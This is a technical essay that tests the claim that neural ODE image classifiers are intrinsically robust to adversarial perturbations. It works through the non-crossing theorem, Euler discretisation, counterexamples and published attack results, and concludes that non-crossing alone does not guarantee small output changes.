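# Non-crossing trajectories and time-invariance as arguments for the robustness of neural ODEs

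## Neural ODE classifiers and the claim to be judged

A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) is a neural network block that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The block takes a feature vector as a starting point, moves it for a fixed time according to a learned rule of motion, and outputs the point it reaches. Chen and colleagues popularized the name in 2018. A year later, a group at the National University of Singapore argued that image classifiers built around such a block resist adversarial perturbations. They attributed this to the textbook fact that solutions of a differential equation that start from different points never meet. Papers on robust networks still repeat the argument.

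An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a network answer wrongly. In a photograph, it may shift each pixel by a few brightness levels out of 255, too little for a person to notice, yet a network that had labelled the picture "dog" now labels it "car". Random noise spreads over thousands of directions, most of which barely affect the prediction, while an attacker with access to the network can calculate a direction that affects it a great deal. A classifier may therefore tolerate heavy noise but fail under a far smaller adversarial perturbation.

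### From a residual block to a differential equation

The construction grew out of residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input: the new feature vector is z + f(z), where f stands for a few trainable layers. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations*, set this update beside the forward Euler method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically. Euler's method takes the rate of change at the current point, multiplies it by a time step h, and adds the result:

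z(t + h) ≈ z(t) + h · f(z(t), t)

With h = 1 this is a residual block. Now make the steps smaller and take more of them, so that the total time T stays the same. In the limit the sequence of jumps becomes a smooth path that satisfies

dz/dt = f(z, t), with z(0) the block's input and z(T) its output.

The path z(t) from one starting point is a trajectory (also called an integral curve in the papers). The flow map is the function that sends each starting point z(0) to its end point z(T). The weights in f may change with t. In *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026) make them piecewise constant in time, and taking one Euler step of length 1 per constant interval then gives an ordinary residual network.

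A flow map can increase or decrease the distance between inputs, as a one-dimensional example shows. With f(z) = z and T = 1, a single residual block gives 2z, ten Euler steps of 0.1 give about 2.59z, and the exact flow map gives about 2.72z. Under the exact flow map, two inputs that start 0.10 apart end about 0.27 apart. The amplification factor is the distance between two trajectories at time T divided by their distance at time 0, which here is about 2.72. With f(z) = −z the factor is about 0.37, so the same two inputs end closer together.

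This factor is different from the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that its outputs never differ by more than L times the difference between its inputs. L on its own always refers to f as a function of z. Both f(z) = z and f(z) = −z have L = 1, but the flow map of the first stretches distances and the flow map of the second shrinks them. So L limits how sharply the velocity varies with z, but does not by itself determine how far apart two trajectories end up.

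### The three parts of an ODENet

A neural ODE returns a vector of the same dimension as its input, so it cannot turn an image into ten class scores by itself. *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Yan, Du and colleagues, 2019) puts it in the middle of a classifier called an ODENet. A convolutional feature extractor turns the image into a feature map, which the neural ODE then transforms. A final classifier averages each channel over the image and applies a linear layer to produce the scores.

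These networks are small. The version for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has two convolutional layers in the extractor, two inside f, and about 140,000 parameters in total. With T = 1 and Euler's method at step 0.1, the working block is a chain of ten residual updates with shared weights. The comparison model is a trained convolutional network (CNN) with the same extractor and classifier and an ordinary residual block in between.

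The differential equation governs only the middle part of the classifier, so a theorem about its trajectories applies to feature vectors, while an attacker changes pixels. Yan and colleagues address this gap with weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, which they expect to keep the extractor from turning a small change in the image into a large change in the features. But weight decay sets no upper limit on either the weights or the change in features. In the MNIST extractor, each convolution also feeds a normalisation layer that rescales its output, so smaller convolution weights need not mean smaller changes in the features.

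### What robustness depends on

The robustness of a classifier at a given input is the largest size below which every perturbation leaves the predicted class unchanged. The calculation below measures size by Euclidean length. Attacks on images more often limit the largest change to any single pixel, and this limit is called the budget, ε.

Suppose the last layer gives class j the score s_j = w_j · z(T) + b_j, and the network predicts class c because s_c is the highest. The margin is the gap between s_c and the runner-up. For a rival j to overtake, the end state z(T) has to move by at least (s_c − s_j) / ‖w_c − w_j‖. Now follow a perturbation of size δ through the network. The extractor moves the features by at most Kδ, where K is the extractor's Lipschitz constant. The neural ODE block turns that into a movement of at most AKδ, where A is the largest amplification factor between the original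 features and any that the perturbation can reach. The prediction is therefore safe as long as, for every rival class j,

δ < (s_c − s_j) / (A · K · ‖w_c − w_j‖)

With a score gap of 2, an extractor constant of 4, an amplification factor of 5 and ‖w_c − w_j‖ = 1, no perturbation smaller than 0.1 can change the class. Halving the amplification factor doubles this guarantee, provided the score gap stays the same. But the gap can change with the amplification. For example, a block that multiplies every feature vector by ten, followed by a linear layer without bias terms, also multiplies every score gap by ten, so the classifier is exactly as robust as it would be without the block. The amplification factor therefore means little unless the score gap is also known, and a small factor does not help much when the extractor constant is large.

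The inequality gives a lower bound on robustness. The true robustness may be much higher, because the worst cases of the three parts need not coincide. If an attack finds a perturbation of size ε that changes the class, the robustness at that input is at most ε. A failed attack doesn't establish a bound, since a better search might have succeeded.

Three attacks recur in this literature:

- **FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the image and shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss.
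- **PGD**, projected gradient descent, repeats this with many small steps and pulls the image back within the budget after each one. It is the stronger of the two.
- **AutoAttack** runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Three of the four follow gradients; the last one needs only the network's output scores, which makes it useful against networks whose gradients mislead the search.

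Yan and colleagues used random Gaussian noise, FGSM and PGD. They perturbed images that the network had classified correctly and reported the percentage that it still classified correctly, which is how often that particular attack failed at that budget.

### The two claims and their history

Yan and colleagues make the first claim in *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (ICLR 2020), to explain why ODENets had scored higher than the matched CNNs in their experiments. They offer what they call an intuitive understanding, that a trajectory cannot cross its neighbours and so stays between them. They conclude: "we opine that due to this non-intersecting property, ODENets are intrinsically robust". They are less cautious in the introduction, where they write that a slightly perturbed input yields a trajectory that "would not change too much from the original one", and that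 CNNs lack this built-in regularisation. In the abstract, they recommend neural ODEs as a basic block for robust networks "due to their intrinsic robustness".

The second claim concerns the time-invariant steady neural ODE (TisODE), which Yan and colleagues propose as an improved version. They remove t from the dynamics, so that the rule of motion f(z) is the same at every moment, and add a steady-state loss, which penalises movement of the state between times T and 2T during training. Grönwall's inequality bounds the separation of two trajectories by an exponential in the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, but they find that constant very difficult to bound directly, so they look for another way to keep neighbouring trajectories together. They argue that if the steady-state loss is small, the outputs of certain nearby starting points settle around the original output, and "Consequently,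 the model is robust."

Non-crossing was first used prominently in this field to point out a limitation of neural ODEs. *Augmented Neural ODEs* (Dupont, Doucet and Teh, 2019), which Yan and colleagues cite alongside two textbooks, calls the result well known and proves it in a few lines. The paper examines what neural ODEs cannot represent because of such constraints and proposes adding dimensions as a remedy. Within months, the same property was being used to argue that neural ODEs are robust.

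Later papers still use the argument this way. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022) repeats the passage almost word for word, so it is hardly independent support. Pandey, Chasmai and colleagues (2022) go further than the original in *Robust Prototypical Few-Shot Organ Segmentation with Regularized Neural-ODEs*. They work on outlining organs in medical scans from very few labelled examples, where they point out that a small mistake can cost a life. They drop the original's "opine" and state as fact that because the trajectories do not intersect, "perturbations in the input lead to small changes in the output". They credit this argument to their general reference for neural ODEs and cite the TisODE paper separately. They also report a rival explanation, that solvers with adaptive step sizes mask the gradients which attacks rely on. If so, an attack may fail even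 when the network is not robust.

*Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2025) repeats, without objection, the argument that non-crossing makes neural ODEs intrinsically more robust than residual networks. This is odd, because the paper's own method is designed to produce a block that does not greatly amplify a perturbation, and the paper remarks that ordinary gradient training generally does not produce one. Non-crossing holds both before and after the method corrects the weights.

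Shin, Yun and Bae (2026) make a related argument in *Fast adversarial robustness recovery from model parameter exposure*, without naming non-crossing. They argue that neural ODEs preserve the topology of their inputs and suggest that this property, which they note Dupont and colleagues saw as a limitation, can improve robustness. They cite Yan and colleagues and an earlier experimental study as evidence that neural ODEs are inherently more stable. Their own defence, however, relies on an explicit bound on the Lipschitz constant. Similarly, Purohit (2023) lists non-crossing as his first proposition in *Ortho-ODE*, but according to De Marinis and colleagues, his method gets its robustness from orthogonal layers that limit the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics.

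Objections also came early. *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Song and colleagues, NeurIPS 2021) states that neither non-crossing nor the steady-state constraint can guarantee robustness. Yet its abstract says that recent studies have demonstrated neural ODEs to be intrinsically more robust than ordinary networks, so someone who reads only the abstract will see the claim and miss the objection.

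Judging the two claims comes down to these questions:

1. Can the trajectories of the network in question cross? The theorem sets conditions on f, and a computer takes finite steps where the theorem assumes a continuous path.
2. If they cannot cross, does it follow that a small change of the input makes only a small change of the output, in one dimension or in the thousands of dimensions of a feature map?
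3. How far can two nearby inputs separate, given what one knows about f?
4. Which perturbations does the TisODE argument cover, and can an attacker simply choose others?
5. What do the published accuracy figures establish, given the attacks behind them?
6. How much does a particular trained block amplify perturbations, and how would one measure it?
7. What is left of the two claims after that, and which experiments would decide the open part?

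## Checking whether a network's trajectories can cross

The non-crossing theorem is correct for exact solutions of dz/dt = f(z, t). Yan and colleagues assume that f is continuous in t and Lipschitz in z, with a single finite constant L that holds for all states and times. Under these assumptions, two trajectories that start from different points, z₁(0) ≠ z₂(0), satisfy z₁(t) ≠ z₂(t) at every later time t.

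*Augmented Neural ODEs* proves this by running the equation backwards. Suppose the two trajectories meet at time s in state p. The equation can then be solved from p at time s back to time 0. Reversing time only changes the sign of f, so the hypotheses still hold, and by the Picard–Lindelöf theorem the reversed problem has exactly one solution. But both original trajectories, traced backwards from p, solve it, so they must agree all the way back to time 0. This contradicts their different starting points.

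The proof relies on uniqueness, which can fail when f is not Lipschitz. The usual example is dz/dt = 3z^(2/3). The constant z = 0 solves it, and so does z = t³, whose derivative 3t² equals 3(t³)^(2/3). Both solutions equal 0 at t = 0, so the starting point no longer determines the trajectory. Different starting points can also lead to the same state. The solution z = (t − 1)³ starts at −1 and reaches the constant solution at t = 1. Uniqueness fails here because the slope of f grows without limit near zero, so f has no finite Lipschitz constant L there.

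Neural networks seldom have this defect. Linear layers and convolutions are Lipschitz, and so is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, despite its corner there. Group normalisation, which Yan and colleagues use inside f, also has a finite L, but it may be large. The layer subtracts the mean of a group of channels and divides by their standard deviation, with a small constant in the denominator to keep the division finite. If that constant is 0.00001, the default in PyTorch, the layer can stretch differences between nearly uniform feature maps by a factor of about 316, before applying its learned scale. The size of L doesn't affect whether exact trajectories cross, but it does matter when a computer approximates them with finite steps.

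The hypotheses are also slightly stronger than necessary for non-crossing. It is enough for f to be Lipschitz on every bounded region, provided the trajectories last until time T. The global condition ensures that they do. Without it, they may not. For dz/dt = z², the trajectory from z = 1 is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. The weights can also jump in time. If they are piecewise constant, as in the networks of Kuehn and Wöhrer, we can apply the theorem to each interval separately.

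### Meeting at the same time

The theorem rules out two trajectories being in the same state at the same time, but one can still pass through a state that the other visited earlier. For example, the trajectories of dz/dt = 1 − 2t are z(0) + t − t². The one that starts at 0 climbs to 0.25 at t = 0.5 and returns to 0 at t = 1, and the one that starts at 0.1 stays exactly 0.1 above it. Both pass through every state between 0.1 and 0.25, but at different times. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on generative models, states the result in this same-time form for time-dependent velocity fields. The ODENet block takes t as an extra input channel, so its trajectories may cross in a plot without a time axis even though the theorem holds.

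Time-invariant dynamics f(z) are more restrictive. If one trajectory reaches a state that another has already visited, it must follow the same route from there, with a fixed delay. *Constructive interpolation and generalization rates for neural ODEs* (2026) illustrates the restriction with a checkerboard on a square, where the network has to send points in the even cells to one corner region and points in the odd cells to the opposite one. The paper attributes the difficulty to trajectories that cannot cross, and argues that time-dependent dynamics overcome it by using time as an additional coordinate. This makes more routes available, but two different starting points still cannot share an end point at time T.

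By the theorem, the flow map at time T is one-to-one. Under the same hypotheses, it is continuous and has a continuous inverse, because one can run the equation backwards from any end state. In one dimension, the flow must also preserve order. If points starting at −1 and 1 changed places, their difference would go from 2 to −2 and pass through zero, so their trajectories would meet. When *Augmented Neural ODEs* trained a flow on this swap, the flow sent all inputs to about zero, which was the best it could do under squared error. An exact flow can squeeze inputs into a tiny interval like this, but it can't send two of them to the same point.

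A one-to-one map with a continuous inverse is the whole content of non-crossing, and no distance appears in it. With T = 1, the dynamics f(z) = 6.9z multiply every distance by about 1,000 and f(z) = −6.9z divide it by about 1,000. Neither lets trajectories cross. (How fast distances can grow is a separate question, which needs L or something sharper.)

Non-crossing prevents the block from completely removing a perturbation. A defender would like the features of an image and those of its perturbed copy to reach the same state, because the final classifier would then give both the same scores and the attack would fail. The theorem rules this out inside the block. The two states still differ at the end, by a little or a lot, and one can in principle recover the original difference by solving backwards.

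### Networks that take finite steps

The network that actually classifies images does not follow exact trajectories. It takes Euler steps z + hf(z), and the backwards proof says nothing about such a step. A different condition guarantees that the step is one-to-one: hL < 1. Suppose two states z and w land on the same point, so that z + hf(z) = w + hf(w). Then

‖z − w‖ = h‖f(z) − f(w)‖ ≤ hL‖z − w‖,

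and since hL < 1, this is possible only if z = w.

Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018), in *Invertible Residual Networks*, prove the corresponding theorem for residual blocks. They also show that, in the present notation, one step multiplies the distance between two states by at least 1 − hL and at most 1 + hL. To invert a step, they guess the input, compute the correction it would have received, subtract that correction from the output, and repeat with the result as the next guess. *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators* (2025) reports that 10 to 20 repetitions are usually enough for a small error. The guarantee also holds along the straight line between the start and the end of a step, since a partial step is a step with a smaller h.

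Once hL reaches 1, whether the network's trajectories can cross depends on f. The table compares the Euler network with the exact flow map, using ten steps of size h = 0.1 to reach T = 1.

| f(z) | hL | One Euler step | Ten Euler steps | Exact flow map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5z | 0.5 | 0.5z | 0.001z | 0.0067z |
| −10z | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.000045z |
| −15z | 1.5 | −0.5z | 0.001z | 0.0000003z |
| −25z | 2.5 | −1.5z | 58z | about 10⁻¹¹ z |
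| 10z | 1 | 2z | 1,024z | 22,026z |

With f(z) = −10z, the first step sends every input to 0, so the computed trajectories all meet even though the exact ones never do. With f(z) = −15z, each step reverses the order of the inputs. If the steps are drawn as straight lines, all the paths cross at 0 when t ≈ 0.067, although the full step is still one-to-one. The disagreement is worse for f(z) = −25z, because the exact flow shrinks differences almost to nothing while the Euler network enlarges them by a factor of 58. The last row shows that hL < 1 is sufficient but not necessary for the steps to be one-to-one, since f(z) = 10z violates the condition and its steps are still one-to-one.

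A classifier that sends every input to 0 is useless, but a network can also discard only the features it doesn't need. With two features and f(z₁, z₂) = (0, −10z₂), the first Euler step keeps z₁ and sets z₂ to 0. If the class depends only on z₁, this network removes any perturbation of z₂, and it can do so only because it violates the non-crossing property.

Yan and colleagues chose a step of 0.1 to balance computation against the continuity of the flow. At that step size, the condition guarantees non-crossing only if L is below 10. In one additional MNIST experiment they used a step of 0.05, which raises the limit to 20. They give no value of L for any trained network. If L were above the limit for the networks they tested, the theorem they cite would not rule out crossing, although the trajectories might still not cross, as the last row of the table shows.

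The same condition applies to the convolutional networks on the other side of their comparison. With h = 1, it makes a residual block one-to-one whenever the block's correction has a Lipschitz constant below 1. Behrmann and colleagues enforce this by rescaling the weights, and their image classifiers perform about as well as unconstrained ones on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small colour photographs. They also train an unconstrained residual network on a one-dimensional task and show that its paths cross and collapse into one another. A residual network may therefore have non-crossing paths even though an ODENet solved with Euler's method may not. Depth alone doesn't determine whether paths cross either. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022) prove in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* that the gap between a residual network and its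 differential equation need not vanish with more layers if the layers do not vary smoothly with depth.

### Trained networks whose paths cross

For a fixed f, smaller steps bring the computed path closer to the exact one, but training adjusts f to whatever step size is in use. Ott, Katiyar and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of this in *ResNet After All?*. Their main example has points on three concentric rings in the plane, with the inner and outer rings in one class and the middle ring in the other. The model is a time-invariant neural ODE followed by a linear classifier, with no feature extractor before the ODE.

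Ott and colleagues trained the neural ODE once with a small step and once with a step of 1/2, which divides the block into two steps. Both versions reached very high accuracy. In the two-step version, the paths of points from different classes crossed, and the classifier relied on these crossings. When they ran the same trained weights with a step of 1/4, which is closer to the exact solution, accuracy fell sharply. The version trained with the small step kept its accuracy under finer solvers. They conclude that the two-step model is a residual network without a valid interpretation as a differential equation. Citing Yan and colleagues by name, they write that anyone who wants to use results from the theory of differential equations to increase robustness needs trajectories that do not cross.

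*When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?* (Ott, Hennig and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, contains a case that challenges the idea that suitable data will prevent crossing. The data come from a differential equation that describes a particle sliding with friction through a landscape with three valleys. The network has to predict from the particle's initial position and velocity where it will come to rest. Paths still crossed in the network trained with step size 1/8, but not in the one trained with step size 1/256.

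Ott and colleagues count two drawn paths as crossing if they share a point, even at different times. Exact time-invariant trajectories can't cross even in this sense, so the crossings in these experiments do show that the network has stopped following its equation. They don't show that two inputs end in the same state. For example, take the rotation f(x, y) = (−y, x), which has L = 1, with a step of h = 0.5. The path from (1, 0) goes straight up to (1, 0.5). The path from (1, 0.25) starts on that line and leaves it for (0.875, 0.75). The drawn paths cross, even though hL is 0.5 and every step is one-to-one.

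The experiments suggest a check that needs no estimate of L, which is to run the trained network with a more accurate solver and see whether the network stays as accurate. With this check, Ott and colleagues found that the smallest adequate number of Euler steps was between 9 and 16 for MNIST, between 17 and 33 for CIFAR-10, and between 65 and 129 for the rings. Yan and colleagues used ten steps, which is within the MNIST range and below the CIFAR-10 range. The comparison is only rough, since Ott and colleagues apply the block directly to pixels and Yan and colleagues place a feature extractor before it. But it suggests that ten steps is borderline, and Yan and colleagues do not report what happens to a trained ODENet when the solver changes. *Continuous-in-Depth Neural Networks* (2020) found the same dependence on the solver in a model of a physical system. The version trained with Euler's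 method became less accurate when the time step was halved, while one trained with a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method did not.

The check can mislead in two ways. First, accuracy may drop without any crossing, because small errors accumulate into a pattern that the classifier has learned to use. In one constructed example, a straight line can separate the computed end points of two classes at a step size of about 0.003 but not at 0.0003, and no paths cross at either size. Second, a plot without crossings is inconclusive, because paths may cross at another step size or from other starting points. Ott and colleagues construct dynamics for which paths from one set of starting points cross at step size 1/2 but not at 1 or 1/32. With a second set of starting points, paths cross at step size 1 as well.

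Ott and colleagues saw the same loss of accuracy with solvers that choose their own step size, in networks trained with a loose error tolerance. A loose tolerance can also interfere with the gradients an attacker uses. To fix the loss of accuracy, they compare the network's accuracy under the training solver and a more precise solver every 50 iterations. They halve the step size if the two accuracies differ by more than ten percentage points, and otherwise increase it by a tenth. On CIFAR-10 this settled at an average of about 22 steps and gave 55% accuracy, about the same as a search over fixed step sizes.

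### The layers before and after the block

Even a perfectly solved neural ODE is one-to-one only between its own input and output. *Augmented Neural ODEs* points out that placing ordinary convolutions before the ODE block gives up invertibility, and every version of the ODENet has such convolutions. In the version for ImgNet10, a ten-class selection from ImageNet, each image has 128 × 128 pixels in three colours, or 49,152 numbers. Strided convolutions and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, reduce these to a feature map of 4,096 numbers. No continuous map from 49,152 dimensions to 4,096 can be one-to-one, so some different images must have the same features before the differential equation starts.

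The final classifier also merges states. Its only input is the 64 channel averages, so any two end states with the same averages receive identical scores. A perturbation can disappear in these outer layers even if no trajectories meet in the block.

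## Testing the step from non-crossing to small output changes

Non-crossing keeps two trajectories from meeting, while robustness requires that they do not move far apart. Yan and colleagues connect the two with an argument about a state that is a single number. Let z₁(t) be the trajectory of an unperturbed feature, and choose two more trajectories, z₂ starting slightly below it and z₃ slightly above. None of the three can cross, so z₁ stays between z₂ and z₃. Now shift the starting point of z₁ by less than its distance to either neighbour. The perturbed trajectory z̃₁ also starts between z₂ and z₃, so it stays there too. At time T, both z₁ and z̃₁ therefore lie in the interval from z₂(T) to z₃(T), and

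|z̃₁(T) − z₁(T)| ≤ |z₃(T) − z₂(T)|

For a CNN, they write, "there is no such bound", and they conclude from this contrast that ODENets are intrinsically robust.

The inequality is correct, but it doesn't support the conclusion. The neighbours z₂ and z₃ are perturbed versions of z₁, one shifted down and one shifted up. The inequality therefore bounds the effect of one perturbation by the combined effect of two larger ones. It guarantees a small deviation only if those two perturbations have small effects, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

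Choosing neighbours closer to z₁ does not help. The interval between z₂(T) and z₃(T) shrinks, but so do the perturbations it covers, and the ratio of the interval's width to the size of those perturbations can stay as large as before.

The ODE dz/dt = 5z with T = 1 multiplies every starting point by e⁵ ≈ 148.4. Starting points of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 end near 133.6, 148.4 and 163.3. Their order is preserved, but the gap between the outer two grows from 0.2 to 29.7. Perturbing the starting point from 1 to 1.05 moves the output to 155.8, which is still between the outer two outputs, as non-crossing requires, but 7.4 away from the original output. If the final classifier changes its answer at z(T) = 150, the unperturbed output is 1.6 below the threshold, and a perturbation of 0.011 to the starting point is enough to cross it.

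Yan and colleagues come close to conceding that non-crossing alone does not keep output changes small. They introduce TisODE by saying that the key to improving robustness is to control the difference between neighbouring trajectories. If non-crossing already controlled that difference, TisODE would add little.

### Two neighbours in the plane enclose nothing

The inequality does hold in one dimension, where a curve that starts between two others must stay between them if they never cross. It can fail for a feature map, which has thousands of dimensions, because the curve can then go around the other two without crossing them.

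A flow in the plane is enough to show this. The state is (x, y), with dx/dt = 0 and dy/dt = b(x), where b is a triangular bump that equals 10 at x = 0, falls linearly to 0 at x = ±0.1, and is 0 elsewhere. Each point moves straight up at a constant speed that depends only on x, so the trajectories never cross. The dynamics are Lipschitz with L = 100, and three ReLU units can represent them.

With T = 1, the neighbours (−0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0) do not move, so they stay 0.2 apart. The point (0, 0) between them moves to (0, 10). A perturbed start at (0.05, 0) ends at (0.05, 5), about 5 units from the original output. The one-dimensional inequality would limit the deviation to 0.2. Euler's method solves this equation exactly at any step size, so the deviation does not come from using finite steps.

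A weaker form of confinement holds in higher dimensions. The flow map sends the surface of a ball of starting points to the surface of the ball's image, so the image of the whole sphere encloses the image of every point inside it. In the bump example, the circle of radius 0.1 around the origin becomes a closed curve 0.2 wide and about 10 high. The curve encloses the same area as the circle, but a steeper bump would make it arbitrarily tall.

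It follows that, among all perturbations up to a given length, some perturbation of the full length moves the block's output at least as far as any shorter one. This narrows the search for the worst perturbation but puts no limit on its effect. The argument also requires the entire sphere of perturbations, since part of a sphere doesn't enclose a point. In the 4,096-dimensional feature map of the ImgNet10 network, that sphere has 4,095 dimensions, so a handful of neighbouring trajectories gives little information about the rest.

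*Constructive interpolation and generalization rates for neural ODEs* proves that, for any finite set of distinct inputs in two or more dimensions and any choice of distinct targets, some neural ODE sends each input exactly to its target. The theorem has no condition on distances, so even though trajectories cannot cross, two inputs may be a thousandth apart and their targets a thousand apart. For N inputs, 2N ReLU units suffice if their switching thresholds can change at a constant rate. For networks whose weights change over time, the proof uses sliding motions like the one in the bump example.

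The same kind of network can also be robust. With enough units, its flow can send each of several separate convex regions into a tiny ball around a chosen target. If the final classifier gives each ball a single class, perturbing an input within its region cannot change the predicted class. The number of units the proof requires grows very quickly as the gaps between regions narrow. Trajectories do not cross in either the fragile or the robust network, so the difference must come from the weights.

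### The contrast with convolutional networks

The statement that CNNs have "no such bound" could mean two things, and it is wrong in both senses.

Every increasing function of one variable, including 1,000x, keeps a perturbed output between the outputs of two neighbouring inputs, so this property is not unique to neural ODEs. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Approximation Capabilities of Neural ODEs and Invertible Residual Networks*, prove that one-dimensional residual networks preserve order whenever the correction in each block has a Lipschitz constant below 1. They also trained such a network, with five blocks, to turn x into −x for values between −10 and 10. Its mean squared error was 33.39, about the same as for a network that always answers 0. It could not do better than that because it preserves order, even though it contains no differential equation.

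The statement could also mean that nothing limits how far a CNN's output can deviate, but each layer has a finite Lipschitz constant, and the product of these constants bounds the deviation. This bound may be far too large to be useful. The interval between z₂(T) and z₃(T) may also be too large, and computing it requires first finding where the neighbours end up.

For scalar inputs, an unconstrained network can compute the triangular bump, which gives 0 for both neighbours and 10 for the point between them, but a scalar flow cannot. Running the smallest and largest perturbed inputs gives the full range of a scalar flow's outputs. This test does not work for ODENets whose state has more than one dimension, because the flow in the plane computes the same bump in its y-coordinate.

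### One-to-one networks under attack

If being one-to-one made a network robust, invertible networks that do not solve a differential equation should be robust too. Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, attacked two such networks, GLOW and RealNVP. Each maps an image through invertible layers to a vector of the same size. The model treats these vectors as draws from a normal distribution and uses this to calculate a score for the image, the negative log-likelihood in bits per dimension. A higher score means a less probable image.

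Pope and colleagues adapted PGD to increase this score. The table gives GLOW's average scores on CIFAR-10 when they trained it on clean images, adversarial images, or an equal mixture of the two.

| Training images | No attack | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.4 | 6.3 | 14 | 320 | 2,000,000 |
| Adversarial | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Mixed | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 |

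All three rows come from the same invertible architecture. At a budget of 8, the cleanly trained model's score rose to two million, while the other two scores stayed below 6. RealNVP was also vulnerable. On a set of celebrity faces, 50 attack steps raised its score from 2.9 to 24.9, while uniform noise raised it only to 5.8.

A linear model shows how a one-to-one map can be this sensitive. Pope and colleagues calculate that, for an input at the mean of the data, the most damaging perturbation is in the direction in which the data vary least. An invertible linear map that gives the data equal spread in all directions must stretch that direction the most. If the map increases the standard deviation in that direction from 0.001 to 1, a perturbation of 0.01 moves the output by 10.

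These attacks are indirect evidence about classifiers because they changed likelihood scores, not class labels, and the score also includes a term for how the network changes volume. Pope and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Fetaya, Jacobsen and Zemel, which found that even nearly optimal conditional generative models are vulnerable to attack when used as classifiers.

### Copying a fragile classifier into a neural ODE

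A construction by Zhang and colleagues settles whether non-crossing can guarantee robustness by itself. Take any trained network F that turns p input numbers into r class scores. Attach r zeros to the input x, so that the state is (x, y) with y = 0 at the start, and let it follow

dx/dt = 0, dy/dt = F(x)

The input part stays fixed, so y changes at the constant rate F(x), and the trajectories are parallel straight lines. At T = 1 the state is (x, F(x)), and a linear layer that reads off the last r numbers returns the scores of the original network. If F is Lipschitz, so are these dynamics, and the non-crossing theorem applies.

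For MNIST, the state would have 784 pixel values and 10 scores, or 794 numbers. Suppose F is a CNN that FGSM fools at some small budget. The neural ODE gives the same scores as F on every image, so the same perturbations fool it. It is also time-invariant, and ten Euler steps of 0.1 give the same result as the exact solution. (The flow with the triangular bump is the smallest case of this construction, with one input and one output.)

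Ordinary networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region arbitrarily closely, so neural ODEs with added dimensions can too. Their non-crossing trajectories therefore do not rule out any continuous classifier, even a fragile one. A looser kind of approximation does not require added dimensions. *Neural Flows* (2021) cites a result that neural ODEs followed by a suitable family of final maps can approximate continuous maps in the L^p sense, which measures average error. Large errors can therefore remain in regions of small volume, where an attacker might find them.

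The construction doesn't show that training would produce such a network. Training might favour gentler flows for some other reason, but anyone arguing this would have to name that reason and test it.

### Nested classes and forced stretching

Without added dimensions, non-crossing can make a flow stretch more. In an example from *Augmented Neural ODEs*, one class fills a disc and the other fills a ring around it, with a gap between them. A flow moves the points of the plane, and a linear classifier then has to separate the classes with a straight line. The image of the ring still encloses the image of the disc, so some of the ring must end up on the disc's side of the line, and perfect separation is impossible.

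Training uses only finitely many points, though, so the flow can fit them all by opening a gap in the ring between two of them. In the experiment, the flow first pushed the disc against the ring, stretching the ring until it eventually broke apart and let the disc through. After that, the solver had to evaluate f many more times.

The least stretching that such a crack requires depends on how closely the training points are spaced. Suppose 100 training points lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 inside the ring, about 0.063 apart. The flow brings all of them to the correct side of the line but carries some point of the disc 1 unit beyond it. The image of the circle has to pass around that point, so the arc between some two adjacent training points must start on the correct side, reach at least 1 unit past the line, and come back. The flow has therefore stretched an arc 0.063 long to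 at least 2 units, a minimum factor of about 32. With 200 training points, the minimum factor would be about 64.

The far end of that arc is on the wrong side of the line, so the network misclassifies it. It is also within 0.032 of a training point that the network classifies correctly. So in this example, non-crossing guarantees an adversarial perturbation of at most 0.032. This guarantee does not apply to a network that can fold the plane.

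Adding one dimension also lets the flow separate the disc from the ring. The flow can lift the disc out of the plane so that a flat surface separates the two classes, and it then needs to stretch only the empty gap, where the label changes. *Augmented Neural ODEs* compared flows with and without added dimensions after both had reached almost zero training loss. The flow in the plane had squeezed the disc through the ring, while the augmented flow gave reasonable outputs everywhere. Although trajectories do not cross in either model, the augmented flow also did well on slices of the disc and ring left out of the training data, while the flow in the plane did poorly.

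Something similar may happen with images, but the evidence is less direct. On CIFAR-10, a neural ODE without added channels needed about 100 evaluations of f to reach the same loss that one with added channels reached in about 50. When a neural ODE overfitted MNIST, its flow could become so distorted that the solver needed steps too small for the computer to represent. The number of evaluations shows how hard a flow is to solve, which is related to how much it stretches but doesn't measure it. It is also unclear whether image classes surround one another in this way.

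### The best case for the argument

Non-crossing does restrict what a flow without added dimensions can represent, and restricting a network can in principle make it more robust. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this restriction. If a map leaves every point on a dividing surface in place but moves some other point from one side to the other, no time-invariant flow in the same space can produce it. For example, no such flow can reflect the plane across a line.

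The restriction seems to matter for photographs. Zhang and colleagues lowered a neural ODE's test loss on CIFAR-10 by adding channels of zeros to the images. With enough convolutional filters, the improvement slowed after three added channels, which doubled the number of dimensions. According to their theory, doubling is enough to represent any continuous one-to-one map with a continuous inverse.

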